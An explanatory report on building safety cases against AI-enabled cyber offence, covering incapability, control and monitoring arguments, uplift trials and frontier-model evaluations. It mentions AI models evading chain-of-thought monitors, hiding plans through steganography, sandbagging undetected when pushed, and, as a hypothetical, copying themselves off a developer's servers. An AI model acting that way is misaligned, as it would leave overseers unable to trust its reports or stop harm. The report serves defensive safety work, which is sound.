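# Safety cases for AI misuse in cyber offence: combining incapability, illegibility and monitoring arguments

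## What a safety case is and which arguments it can use against misuse

A safety case is an organised argument, backed by evidence, that using a system for a given purpose in a given setting is safe enough. Operators of nuclear plants, aircraft and railways have written safety cases for decades, and AI researchers have adapted the method to the most capable AI models. An AI safety case can address harms such as cyber misuse, in which a person uses a model to break into computers, write malicious software or knock a service offline. The relevant measure is cyber uplift, which is how much more an attacker can achieve with the model than without it.

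Safety cases developed in industries where no regulator could write a rule for every design. The operator argues why its plant or line is safe, and an assessor accepts the argument or sends it back. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli et al., 2024), an early attempt to apply the method to AI, cites a review that found the practice in six British industries. In nuclear power, the regulator publishes the principles it uses to judge safety. From 1994, the law required British railway companies to have an accepted safety case. After a Royal Air Force Nimrod crashed, however, Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases", so that evaluators would concentrate on finding possible failures.

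Definitions of a safety case for AI differ mainly in how exact they are. Clymer and colleagues require the estimated probability of a catastrophe during a stated period of use to fall below a threshold, such as 0.1%. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) requires only a defensible argument that a system is "acceptably safe to deploy in a given context". Under either definition, a safety case covers a model in a particular setting. A model that customers use through a monitored service needs a different case from the same model with its weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) free to download.

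### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

Suppose a developer wants to sell access to a model, M. The top-level claim of a much simplified safety case could be that M does not enable amateurs to steal files from a small company's network if they could not have done so before. No single test can establish this, so the developer breaks it into smaller claims. One is that amateurs with M's help cannot get from the first compromised computer to the server that holds the files. The argument connecting this claim to the top-level one is that an intruder has to get through several stages, and failure at any one of them ends the attack. The evidence for the smaller claim is a test in which amateurs working with M made 50 attempts on a practice network and never reached the server.

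A defeater is a specific reason why a claim might be false even though the evidence for it is true. The 50 failures may be genuine and M may still be dangerous, because the testers gave it poor instructions and no tools, or because the practice network was better defended than most small companies are. Another defeater applies to the argument rather than the test. If an amateur can pay a criminal to handle the stage M fails at, M's weakness there does not protect anyone. The developer can respond with more evidence, such as new tests with better elicitation (more effort to bring out the most M can do), or can narrow the claim. If neither resolves the doubt, it stays on the record.

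*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out a fuller structure for offensive cyber capabilities. It breaks a main claim into increasingly specific sub-claims, each with its own evidence. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), several of whose staff co-wrote the paper, called the template a proof of concept. AISI added that a full case would also have to cover the people involved, such as whether the organisation has a sound safety culture and whether the relevant staff have the right training.

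Authors usually draw the structure as a diagram. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, a survey of the field, found two notations in common use. Goal structuring notation (GSN) is a flow chart in which rectangles marked G hold the claims, or goals, parallelograms marked S hold the strategy for arguing them, and circles hold the evidence. In the example, G1 would be the claim about amateurs and stolen files, S1 the argument by stages, G2 the claim about reaching the server, and a circle beneath it the 50 attempts. The other notation, claims, arguments, evidence (CAE), has one kind of box for each term in its name. In either notation, a reviewer can see at once which claims lack support.

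Clymer and colleagues allow developers to assign a probability to each box and combine these into an overall risk. But *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applied an established assurance method, Assurance 2.0, to an argument about cyber misuse and found it difficult to quantify confidence in the top claim.

### Four types of argument, and a human adversary

Clymer and colleagues sorted the available arguments into four types and illustrated them with a robber and a diamond. In an inability argument, the robber is an infant who cannot walk yet and so could not steal the diamond under any circumstances. In a control argument, the robber is capable of theft but is in jail. In a trustworthiness argument, the robber is firmly committed to obeying the law. In a deference argument, a security firm vouches that the diamond is safe. They expected developers to move through the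 types in that order as models improve.

The robber in that story represents the AI system, but in misuse the robber is a person and the model is a tool or, at worst, an accomplice. The four types of argument therefore do not all apply equally well to misuse.

An inability argument, also called an incapability argument, applies to misuse unchanged, because the user's intentions make no difference if the model cannot contribute to an attack. The argument is difficult to make because the developer's red team, the people who play the attacker in tests, has to be about as good as real users at finding ways to use the model. Clymer and colleagues rated tests of dangerous capabilities strong as evidence but weak in scalability, since a model able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of those capabilities.

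Control arguments suit misuse well, and Clymer and colleagues wrote them with users in mind. The developer assumes that some users are pursuing their best available strategy for causing harm, then tries to show that none of these strategies gets past the measures in place. The argument works only if nobody can steal the weights, because a thief could run the model with every restriction removed.

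Trustworthiness arguments are hard to apply to misuse because a model with no inclination to harm anyone can still do harm for a user who conceals their purpose, and much legitimate security work looks just like the attack it is meant to prevent. A developer can still make the narrower claim that the model refuses harmful requests and keeps refusing under pressure. Clymer and colleagues call models that give way "pushovers", and they warn that users may collectively put far more effort into wearing a model down than its evaluators did. *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, addresses this concern by describing a hypothetical developer who estimates how much effort it takes to evade the safeguards and uses the estimate in a model of uplift.

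Real deployments combine these types of argument. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, an account of how the company prepared its GPT-6 Astra model for release, describes refusal training, classifiers (programs that sort traffic into harmful and harmless), detecting misuse after it happens, and disrupting attackers' operations. Refusal training supports a trustworthiness argument, while the others are control measures.

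Deference arguments are not yet much help against misuse, because they require an AI adviser at least as credible as a human expert. A safety case still involves a little deference whenever one model monitors another, because the developer has to justify relying on the monitor.

### Written reasoning and monitors

Written reasoning, also called chain of thought, is the text a model produces while working towards an answer or action. The usual account of its origin, given in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), is that developers use reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, to teach a model to write at length before it replies, and that the model learns in the process to try different strategies and recognise its mistakes.

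The text a model writes while reasoning matters for safety because of how language models compute. A model produces one token, a word or fragment of a word, with each forward pass (a single run through the network), and only a limited amount of computation fits into one pass. When the model writes down an intermediate result, later passes can read it and build on it. The model may need this text to solve a hard problem. On an easy problem, it may have already settled the answer, and the text can then be an explanation made up afterwards. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) takes this distinction from experiments by Emmons and colleagues, who found that models of the time reported their steps faithfully when they needed the text to reach the result.

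A monitor is a person or program that reads some record of a model's work and flags signs of harm. The record may include any or all of the user's requests, the model's replies and actions, and its written reasoning. Some monitors block an action before it happens. Others let the system act and shut it down once they find something bad, which Clymer and colleagues call "catch-and-contain". This only helps if the monitor can act before the harm is done. People can read a few cases from a test, but a service with millions of users needs AI monitors. Schulz points out that if AI systems can follow the model's reasoning and people cannot, the developer may still end up making a deference argument.

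### The externalized reasoning argument

In an appendix, Clymer and colleagues combine these pieces into what they call the externalized reasoning argument. The first step is to show that the AI system cannot cause a catastrophe without writing down dangerous plans in language people understand. The second is to show that if it does write them down, a monitor will catch them in time for the system to be stopped. The developer therefore needs both a way to monitor the reasoning and a procedure for responding to what the monitor finds.

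They list three ways in which the argument can fail:

- The system might not need to write its plans down in order to carry them out.
- It might use steganography, the hiding of a message inside text that looks innocent, so that its reasoning raises no suspicion and still contains the plan.
- The plans might be so complex that a monitor does not recognise the danger, even though nothing conceals them.

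For all three, the proposed check is for developers to fine-tune the system (train it further) to evade monitoring in that way and see whether it succeeds. Clymer and colleagues rated the argument strong on practicality and on the strength of evidence it could provide, but only moderate on scalability.

Their version concerns systems that form dangerous plans of their own. When the attacker is human, part of the plan may never reach the model. The user knows what the work is for, but the model's reasoning about its share can be complete and honest and still look harmless. A monitor for misuse therefore has to recognise dangerous work, sometimes across several requests, as well as look for bad intentions in the text.

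### Three routes to the same harm

According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model at the Critical level of cyber capability under its own framework. A safety case for such a model cannot rest on an incapability argument alone, or on monitoring alone. Mowshowitz (2026) relays in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that Astra sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors when testers pushed it to, and that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, is better at evading them in some tests.

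Schulz had already proposed a two-part case. The developer first shows that the model lacks dangerous capabilities when it works without written reasoning, then shows that monitoring can detect any dangerous capabilities the reasoning adds. Any route to catastrophe without monitorable reasoning needs a separate safety case. He sketches the case for a model that tries to copy itself off its developer's servers, but the logic does not depend on whether the model or a user intends the harm.

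The second part of that case combines two problems, whether a monitor can read the text and whether it can detect what the text means. Separating them gives three ways a model can do harmful work, each matching one of the failures Clymer and colleagues listed.

| How the model does the harmful work | Argument that has to cover it | Failure it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Without written reasoning | Incapability: the model cannot do the task under that restriction | The system does not need to write its plans down |
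| With written reasoning a monitor cannot read | Illegibility: such reasoning is too rare or too weak to carry the task | The text hides the plan |
| With written reasoning a monitor can read | Monitoring: detection and a stop come before serious harm | The monitor reads the plan and misses the danger |

Each piece of harmful work falls into one of the three rows, although a long attack may include work from more than one. If a model cannot do the task even with written reasoning, the incapability argument alone covers all three rows.

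Whether a case belongs in the top row depends on whether the model needed the text, not on whether it wrote any. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe reasoning that a model constructs to fit an answer it has already reached, and text that merely gives the network room to compute while the words reflect something else. Both count as work done without written reasoning, even when the text is fluent. Schulz therefore wants tests of what a model can do without written reasoning to allow for computation that the text does not show. He accepts text that does not faithfully record everything the model computes, as long as the model cannot do the dangerous reasoning outside the monitor's view.

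Whether reasoning is readable depends on the reader. A person might follow a passage that a small AI monitor can't, or the other way round, so an illegibility argument has to specify which monitor it applies to. If the developer replaces that monitor, some unreadable reasoning may become readable, or the reverse.

"Illegibility argument" is not a settled term. Published work more often uses "monitorability", as in the title of *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), written by a group with members from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Monitorability is how accurately a monitor can predict a stated property of a model's behaviour from what the monitor is shown, so it depends on the quality of the monitor as well as the legibility of the text. Schulz uses "encoded reasoning" to cover steganography, gradual drift away from ordinary language, and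 "alien reasoning". Davies and Bearman use "illegible" only for text that has visibly drifted, and treat encoded reasoning as a separate threat. An illegibility argument has to address both, and they need different evidence because a reader can see that text has turned into private shorthand but can't see that an ordinary-looking paragraph carries a second meaning.

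## Stating the claim and listing the attacks it must cover

Nobody can test the claim that a model is safe against cyber misuse, because it leaves open what would count as a failure. A testable top claim fixes the model, the access people have to it, the attackers, the level of harm and the period. For the hypothetical model M, a developer could write:

> For six months after release, access to M through the monitored public service will not raise by more than five percentage points the share of people without security training who can steal files from a small company's patched network. The baseline is similar people who have search engines and the best freely downloadable model.

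A trial could refute this claim, and a reviewer who thinks five points too generous can argue for two.

"The model" here means a particular configuration, including its tools and safeguards. OpenAI's published scores for GPT-6 Astra on an internal test of exploit writing came from the version offered to vetted defenders through the Daybreak Blue access programme, not from the default product. In a claim about that version, the attacker is someone who deceived the vetting team or took over a customer's account.

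Access also determines how long the claim has to hold. A company can withdraw a hosted model once it notices misuse, but it cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded the weights. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) describes the resulting risk as persistent and irreversible. Limiting the claim to six months makes little sense for such a model, because the copies will still be in use afterwards. Access can also change quickly. In August 2026, Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* that the Chinese developer Z.ai was limiting its GLM-5.3 model to selected security partners. By mid-October, the research group Epoch AI ranked it as the top open-weight model for cyber capability.

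The developer can describe the attackers using AISI's scale of task difficulty. It runs from technical non-experts, such as data analysts, through apprentices with one to three years of security experience and practitioners with three to ten, to experts with more than ten. The developer should also state how much time and money the attackers have.

### The thresholds companies use

AI companies usually express the level of harm as a threshold in a safety framework, the document that sets out when a model needs stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, found in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (February 2026) that most cyber thresholds are variations on two criteria. A model meets the threshold if it significantly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, or if it can carry out an attack from start to finish with no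 human involved.

The companies word these ideas differently. Several refer to zero-days, which are flaws the software's maker does not know about and so has not fixed.

| Company | What a model at the threshold can do | Term left undefined |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Help a moderately skilled person find new, high-value vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation | "material uplift" |
| Anthropic | Enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks | "significantly" |
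| Google DeepMind | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm at severe scale | "sufficient uplift" |
| Meta | Break into a well-protected corporate network end to end, exploit critical zero-days before defenders can patch them, or cause widespread damage through fraud | "best-practice-protected" |
| Microsoft (High level) | Help a person of low to medium skill carry out highly disruptive attacks | "meaningful uplift" |
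| OpenAI (High level) | Automate whole operations against defended targets, or automate the finding and exploiting of useful vulnerabilities | "reasonably hardened" |

The Frontier Model Forum conceded that developers have to use their own judgement about how much uplift is "significant", which makes companies hard to compare. It also found little agreement on best practice in defending a target. A safety case that uses one of these thresholds needs to replace wording like "significant" with a number or a description of the target.

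The frameworks also say little about highly skilled, well-funded attackers, whom the Forum thought capable of great harm. An online critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, raised a related problem with OpenAI's High level. AI could make human attackers far more effective before it automates anything, and a threshold based on automation would miss that.

The same critique called OpenAI's top level, Critical, "extremely high". A model reaches this level if it can build working zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and execute novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI adopted the framework that includes this level in April 2025 and first treated a model as High in February 2026. In August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that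 it could not rule out Critical for Astra, and it confirmed the rating on 1 September.

OpenAI applied the same Critical wording that the Forum had recorded in February, so the change was in the model. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company has since promised a revised approach that extends beyond the current framework. One reason to want a revision is that Critical is the highest level, so the framework gives the same rating to a model that barely reaches it and a much stronger successor.

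OpenAI made Astra broadly available two days after confirming that the model had crossed a capability threshold, on the grounds that its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. Crossing the threshold means the model is capable enough to need safeguards. The top claim of a safety case is about the risk that remains once those safeguards are in place.

### Listing the pathways

A pathway combines a type of attacker, a method of attack and a target. The developer needs to list the pathways because a claim about harm in general can only be checked one pathway at a time.

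The Frontier Model Forum recommends starting from the worst plausible outcomes. Past disasters can help identify these, such as the Morris Worm of 1988 or NotPetya, the malware that spread through companies around the world in 2017. For each outcome, the developer writes a scenario that names the attacker, the weakness exploited and the likely damage, then breaks the attack into a kill chain, the sequence of steps the attacker must complete. Lockheed Martin's Cyber Kill Chain has seven stages, from researching the target to achieving the final objective. MITRE ATT&CK, a much more detailed catalogue, lists the tactics and techniques that real attackers have used. Microsoft's STRIDE sorts threats by what goes wrong for the defender, such as a faked identity or a service knocked offline.

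The developer then looks for bottlenecks, the steps at which this type of attacker usually fails. Help from a model matters most there, so those steps need tests. A short list for M might look like this:

| Attacker | Method | Target | Likely bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur working alone | Exploiting a published flaw | Small company that has not patched it | Turning a description of the flaw into working code |
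| Fraud gang | Personalised phishing | Employees of a large retailer | Writing convincing messages in bulk |
| Experienced intruder | Spreading from one compromised machine | Hospital network | Finding a route through an unfamiliar system |
| State-backed team | Zero-day exploit | Electricity grid operator | Discovering the flaw |

M's top claim, as written, covers none of these rows. It is limited to attacks on a patched company, and even the amateur is attacking an unpatched one. The developer has to widen the claim, write further claims, or explain why the other pathways do not matter.

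An AI model can also increase harm without making any single attack more likely to succeed. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) presents nine risk models that divide attacks into ATT&CK steps and estimate AI's effect on the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the damage they do. If M leaves the success rate of phishing unchanged but lets a gang send ten times as many messages, the gang will find about ten times as many victims. The claim about M doesn't cover this increase, because it limits only the share of people who succeed.

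No taxonomy guarantees a complete list, because taxonomies largely record what human attackers have already done. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in tests at the research organisation RAND, one AI model saved time and money by building on progress a different model had already made against the same target. A partly repaired system could therefore be more exposed than one would expect from a list of separate attacks.

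### Starting with the easiest pathway

An assessor with limited time starts with the pathway that requires the least from the attacker and the model. If amateurs with M's help cannot break into an unpatched small company, they are unlikely to break into a bank, so one well-run test can replace many. If they succeed, the assessor learns early that the incapability argument fails for at least some of the listed attacks.

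The shortcut assumes a single scale of difficulty, so that anyone who can complete a hard pathway can also complete every easier one. A study of penetration testing, in which testers attack a network with its owner's permission to find weaknesses, suggests otherwise. *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI agent working alone on a practice network with human testers, some of whom used AI. The agent earned more points than the average tester in either group, but it never got from the outer network to an internal machine, which three of the 20 testers without AI did. Testers without AI also made 16 findings that no tester with AI made, 11 of them rated High or Critical.

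Testing only the easiest pathway can also understate uplift. If 95% of amateurs can already complete that pathway without M, M can raise their success rate by at most five percentage points there, but may raise it far more on a harder pathway. The easiest pathway may also be the one a monitor recognises most readily, so good results on it would be little evidence that the monitor can detect a slow, careful intruder. Once safeguards close the easiest route, attackers move to the next one. Starting with the easiest pathway is a sound way to check quickly whether an incapability argument fails, but a monitoring argument needs tests on the pathways that are hardest to detect.

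### What to compare the model with

Uplift is the difference between attackers' success rates with and without a model, so its size depends on what they would have used instead. Suppose 2% of amateurs can break into a practice network unaided, 10% with search engines and ordinary security tools, 30% with a freely downloadable model and 34% with M. M's uplift is 32 percentage points over no help, 24 over search engines and ordinary tools, and 4 over the downloadable model. Only the last figure is within the five-point limit in the claim about M.

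Comparing M with no help exaggerates its effect, because anyone can use a search engine. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) therefore recommend in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that the comparison group have search, documentation and other existing tools. It is harder to decide whether those tools should include other AI models. Of the thresholds in the table above, only Amazon's has an explicit baseline, which requires uplift beyond "other publicly available research or tools".

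The answer matters more as downloadable models improve. On 16 October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reported that GLM-5.3 matched the cyber capability that the best closed models had shown six to seven months earlier. AISI had estimated the lag at four to seven months for models it tested by July, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The two estimates use different tests and models, so they do not show that the lag has grown again.

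The lag also varies with the task. AISI found that GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, was about four months behind on short, specific problems and nearly seven on long simulated attacks, though the second estimate is based on fewer simulations. Axios reported that GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities. A developer who relies on a downloadable baseline should measure it on each pathway instead of applying one average to all.

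The baseline also moves after release. If the lag stayed at six to seven months, a downloadable model would match Astra's September 2026 capability in about March or April 2027. AISI cautions that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that closed models made in April 2026. But if they do, M's uplift over them will shrink while attackers as a whole become more dangerous. A developer could pass the five-point test by delaying M's release, without making M any safer.

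### Harm that another model would have enabled anyway

The case for leaving such harm out is that the developer is deciding about M, and withholding M prevents only the attacks that would not happen without it. A capable alternative is already available. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working one-click exploits before the fixes reached users, for roughly $1,000 each. Withholding M or adding safeguards also has drawbacks. OpenAI expects Astra's safeguards to sometimes interrupt legitimate defensive work, and the safeguards prevent little harm if attackers can switch to an equally capable model.

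The first argument for counting it is that small increases add up. If ten developers in turn release models that each add four points to the previous best, every release stays within a five-point limit, but together they add forty points. Each developer can truthfully attribute the rest of the increase to earlier releases. Competition makes this a practical concern. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. A news report, *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025), attributed the change to pressure to release models quickly.

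An available alternative is also not always a substitute, because someone who would type a question into a public chatbot may never rent the hardware to run a large downloadable model. However, downloadable models may refuse less often. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a finding by SaferAI, a non-profit, that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks it received.

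The argument for leaving the harm out is strongest for models that nobody can recall, and much weaker for a rival's hosted model, which its owner could still restrict or withdraw. A developer can reasonably include downloadable models in the baseline and exclude hosted ones, provided the safety case also reports the total success rate with M. In the earlier example, a reviewer would then see both the 4-point difference and the 34% of amateurs who got in.

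### Measuring uplift with people

A human uplift study gives some people access to a model and compares their results with those of people who lack it. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend three conditions: people alone with ordinary tools, the AI alone, and people working with the AI. They define the uplift ratio as

U = (performance of people with AI) ÷ (performance of people alone).

A ratio of 1 means no uplift. If nobody succeeds without AI but somebody does with it, the ratio is infinite, and they treat this as a sign that the model has given people a new capability. The AI-alone condition shows whether people contribute anything or just pass on the model's output.

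Participants cannot attack real companies, so they work on proxy tasks instead. Vaccaro and colleagues want evidence that results on one task predict results on similar tasks before anyone extends them to real harm. Contrary to usual statistical practice, they also treat missing a dangerous effect as worse than a false alarm. A study should therefore have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would matter. They give a ratio of 5 as an example, but this does not suit every study, because a success rate that is already above 20% without AI cannot rise fivefold.

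*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest cyber trial among recent studies, which RAND ran for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. Half of the 157 participants had access to AI, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Differences in completion rates for whole attack chains were mostly not statistically significant. On the easiest chain, completion was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among technical participants. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. Novices gained most on the opening questions, and the researchers interpreted this as AI helping them get started and stay motivated.

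A statistically insignificant result does not establish that a model is safe. In a hypothetical trial with 40 novices per group and success rates around 30%, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 20 points either way, so the trial could easily miss an uplift of 15 points. Narrowing the margin to five points would take roughly 650 novices per group. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore ask for an equivalence test, which a model passes only if the data rule out an uplift larger than a limit chosen in advance. M's claim already contains such a limit.

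Yu and colleagues found much larger effects. They paired 40 participants by penetration-testing experience and gave one member of each pair Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on a DeepSeek model. After eight hours, the group with AI averaged 66 points and the group without it 27. Thirteen of the 20 people with AI reached internal machines, against three without, a ratio of 4.3. The agent working alone scored 76 but reached no internal machines. The human partners therefore added nothing to the agent's score, but they seem to have made the difference in reaching internal machines. The agent had only one run, so its failure to reach them is weak evidence.

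It remains unclear whether novices or experts gain most from AI. RAND's estimates suggest novices do, but *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (IT Brief New Zealand, 2026) reports the opposite from a competition with 1,078 teams. Hack The Box, the training company that published those results, did not assign AI to teams at random, so the strong teams that used it may have differed from the others in other ways too.

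Researchers must also decide whether to leave the safeguards on. Half of the RAND participants with AI access encountered refusals, so the trial measured capability and safeguards together. That suits a claim about a model as released to the public. An incapability argument needs a trial with the safeguards off, such as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a laboratory trial with 153 novices that used models without safety classifiers.

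Trials on people are slow, and RAND's result was out of date before it was published in May 2026. Sperisen and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running on models available in April. It solved every one, each in under an hour and for less than $20 in total, with prompts that required no knowledge of security. The practice systems had no defenders to notice the intrusion, so the attacks might have been less successful against a real company. Still, anyone able to install the software could now solve challenges that nearly everyone in the trial had failed.

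To keep up with new models, Vaccaro and colleagues propose estimating each model's uplift from its benchmark scores, using a regression fitted to earlier trials. They would run human studies only as spot checks or when a forecast is worrying. RAND's retest suggests a weakness in this plan. A regression fitted to people consulting chatbots in 2025 would contain no data on people who hand the whole attack to an agent. A change in how people use models therefore calls for a new trial, even when the benchmark scores are similar to those of earlier models.

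## Arguing that the model cannot carry out the attack

An incapability argument is the simplest case a developer can make that a model won't enable misuse. If the model cannot carry out the attack even with every safeguard switched off, the developer doesn't have to show that the safeguards work. Goemans and colleagues wrote their cyber template because developers who cited low scores on hacking tests were already making this argument, usually without setting out its steps, any of which can fail.

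### From the objective to the attacks

The top-level objective is that the model poses no unacceptable risk. Goemans and colleagues did not quantify this objective because they thought nobody could yet convert test scores into a reliable probability of harm. They also left out the model's benefits, assuming that whoever decided how much risk is acceptable had already weighed them. The developer divides the objective by type of harm, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, and needs outside assessors or a standard hazard analysis to support the claim that the list is complete. One defeater is that several individually acceptable risks may add up to an unacceptable one.

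The cyber branch then splits into conventional attacks, which resemble past ones, and novel attacks, which have no precedent. Because nobody can write a test for an attack they haven't imagined, the developer has to show that it monitors the model's use and wider threats, that it will revise the safety case when something new appears, and that it can take the model offline in an emergency. Even an incapability case therefore relies partly on monitoring. Harm could still occur before the developer responds, and a company has strong commercial reasons not to withdraw its product. If the model is downloadable, the developer cannot take existing copies offline.

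For conventional attacks, the developer lists pathways, which the template calls risk models. In the worked example, a technical non-expert uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The evidence that the list contains the right pathways is risk modelling by recognised outside experts. The defeater is that governments may keep some attack methods classified, and a developer working from public sources would miss them. The template therefore recommends consulting national cyber agencies.

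The template also takes the shortcut of starting with the easiest pathways. Results from Irregular, a security company that tests models for AI developers, add to the doubts about this shortcut. Irregular sorted 226 attacks on real software and hardware by predicted difficulty. According to its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the Easy challenges, 15% of the Medium ones and 17% of the Hard ones. An assessor would have been wrong to infer from Sol's failure on most of the Easy challenges that it could not solve any of the Hard ones.

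### From the attacks to test scores

The template uses capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs) as proxy tasks. In a CTF, a tester hides a random string, called the flag, in a practice system, and the model has to break in and retrieve it. Scoring is easy to automate because the model either retrieves the flag or does not. One set of challenges covers finding flaws and another covers exploiting them. The developer supports the choice of tasks with experiments or expert opinion showing that success on them predicts success in the real attack. But a company eager to release its model might choose tasks the model does badly on. Scoring skills separately can also understate what a model achieves when it combines them.

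The threshold for each set comes from the scores of people at different levels of skill. Suppose technical non-experts with a search engine solve 15% of the tasks and security apprentices solve 45%. The claim would then be that non-experts using the hypothetical model M solve fewer than 45%. The evidence is a trial with real people or, failing that, experts' estimates of how each group would do. Volunteers may try less hard than criminals would, so the trial may understate what non-experts can do with M.

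Thresholds based on attacker tiers can also miss large increases in attackers' success. M could raise non-experts' success rate from 15% to 44%, almost tripling it, and still pass. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not count increases in the number or scale of attacks either.

Testers must next choose which set-ups to try. People can work with the model through a chat window, the model can work alone as an agent, or an agent can work with some human guidance. An attacker with a little programming skill might build an agent around M that does better than the same attacker chatting with M, so a chat trial alone would miss the danger. The template requires expert support for the choice of set-ups, because testers may leave out the one that matters. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that when XBOW, an offensive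 security company, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, taking away access to the running system hurt the model's performance more than taking away the source code, even when the flaw was purely in the code. A test that supplied only the code would therefore have underestimated the model.

The bottom of the template contains the test results and an independent review to catch mistakes in running or interpreting the tests. Even if the record of failures is accurate, the possibility that the model could have done better remains a serious defeater.

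### Low scores that do not mean low ability

The testers may have done too little to bring out what the model can do, and how much effort is enough depends on the attacker. Ordinary prompts may be enough if the attacker is an amateur. For a state-backed team, Goemans and colleagues expect testers to use the best methods available, including refined prompts, tools such as a web browser, software that lets the model work through many steps, and fine-tuning. Testers keep improving these methods on a separate set of practice tasks until no failure looks accidental and further effort gains little. They should also follow public leaderboards to see what others achieve with similar models, although some people have reasons to keep their improvements private.

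A score can also look low because the highest achievable score is well below 100%. ExploitGym measures whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working exploit. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports the benchmark creators' estimate that only 60–70% of its flaws can be exploited in the way the test requires. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* gives GPT-6 Astra's score as 42.4%. If the slightly revised version OpenAI used has a similar limit, that would be about two-thirds of a 65% maximum.

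The other possibility is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, for example to avoid being shut down. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought it very unlikely that models of the time could do this. OpenAI has since found that when testers push GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, it can underperform undetected. This does not show that Astra underperforms unprompted. The template treats sandbagging as less relevant to misuse than to risks from a model with its own aims. But if a model did hide an ability during testing, a user could later elicit and misuse it even though the safety case had ruled it out.

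Fine-tuning is the main check on both poor prompting and sandbagging. Testers train the model on worked solutions and then give it new tasks of the same kind. Each round of training makes the model more likely to produce the steps of a successful solution, which should bring a sandbagging model's performance closer to its real ability. Goemans and colleagues argue that a scheming model could resist this only after a sudden, large jump in ability, and that steady improvement across a family of models is some evidence against such a jump. If M scored 20% before fine-tuning and 22% afterwards, both problems would become less likely explanations for the low score.

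Testing may underestimate the model because the worked solutions are worse than a method it would have found for itself, or because the training fails to carry over to unfamiliar tasks. A state may also have a private collection of software flaws that makes better training material than anything the testers have. The template addresses these problems with a conservative threshold. If apprentices score 45%, a model score of 22% leaves room for such errors, but 42% does not. The AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* also advises that confidence should fall as scores approach the threshold, until the developer has to rely on safeguards as well.

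A large rise after fine-tuning is harder to interpret. If M went from 20% to 50%, the training might have uncovered a hidden ability or taught a new one. The difference hardly matters for a downloadable model, because attackers can do the same training. If the model is hosted and customers cannot fine-tune it, only an ability it already had is a threat.

### The tests of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and restricted it to roughly 50 companies. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, averaged over five runs of up to 50 million tokens each. No model had completed a task at that level before April 2025. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* relays a later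 comparison in which Mythos Preview scored 68.6% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.4%.

A CTF tests one skill at a time, whereas a real intruder has to chain dozens of steps. The institute therefore built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that each contain a complete attack route. One of these, "The Last Ones", is a corporate network of about 20 machines in four sections. The attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full takeover, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. Across ten runs it completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

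"Cooling Tower" simulates an attack on an industrial control system. Mythos Preview failed it at first because it got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, so the failure was no evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. A later version of the model, which Anthropic also gave to its partners, completed both ranges.

| Model | Complete runs of The Last Ones | Complete runs of Cooling Tower |
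|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
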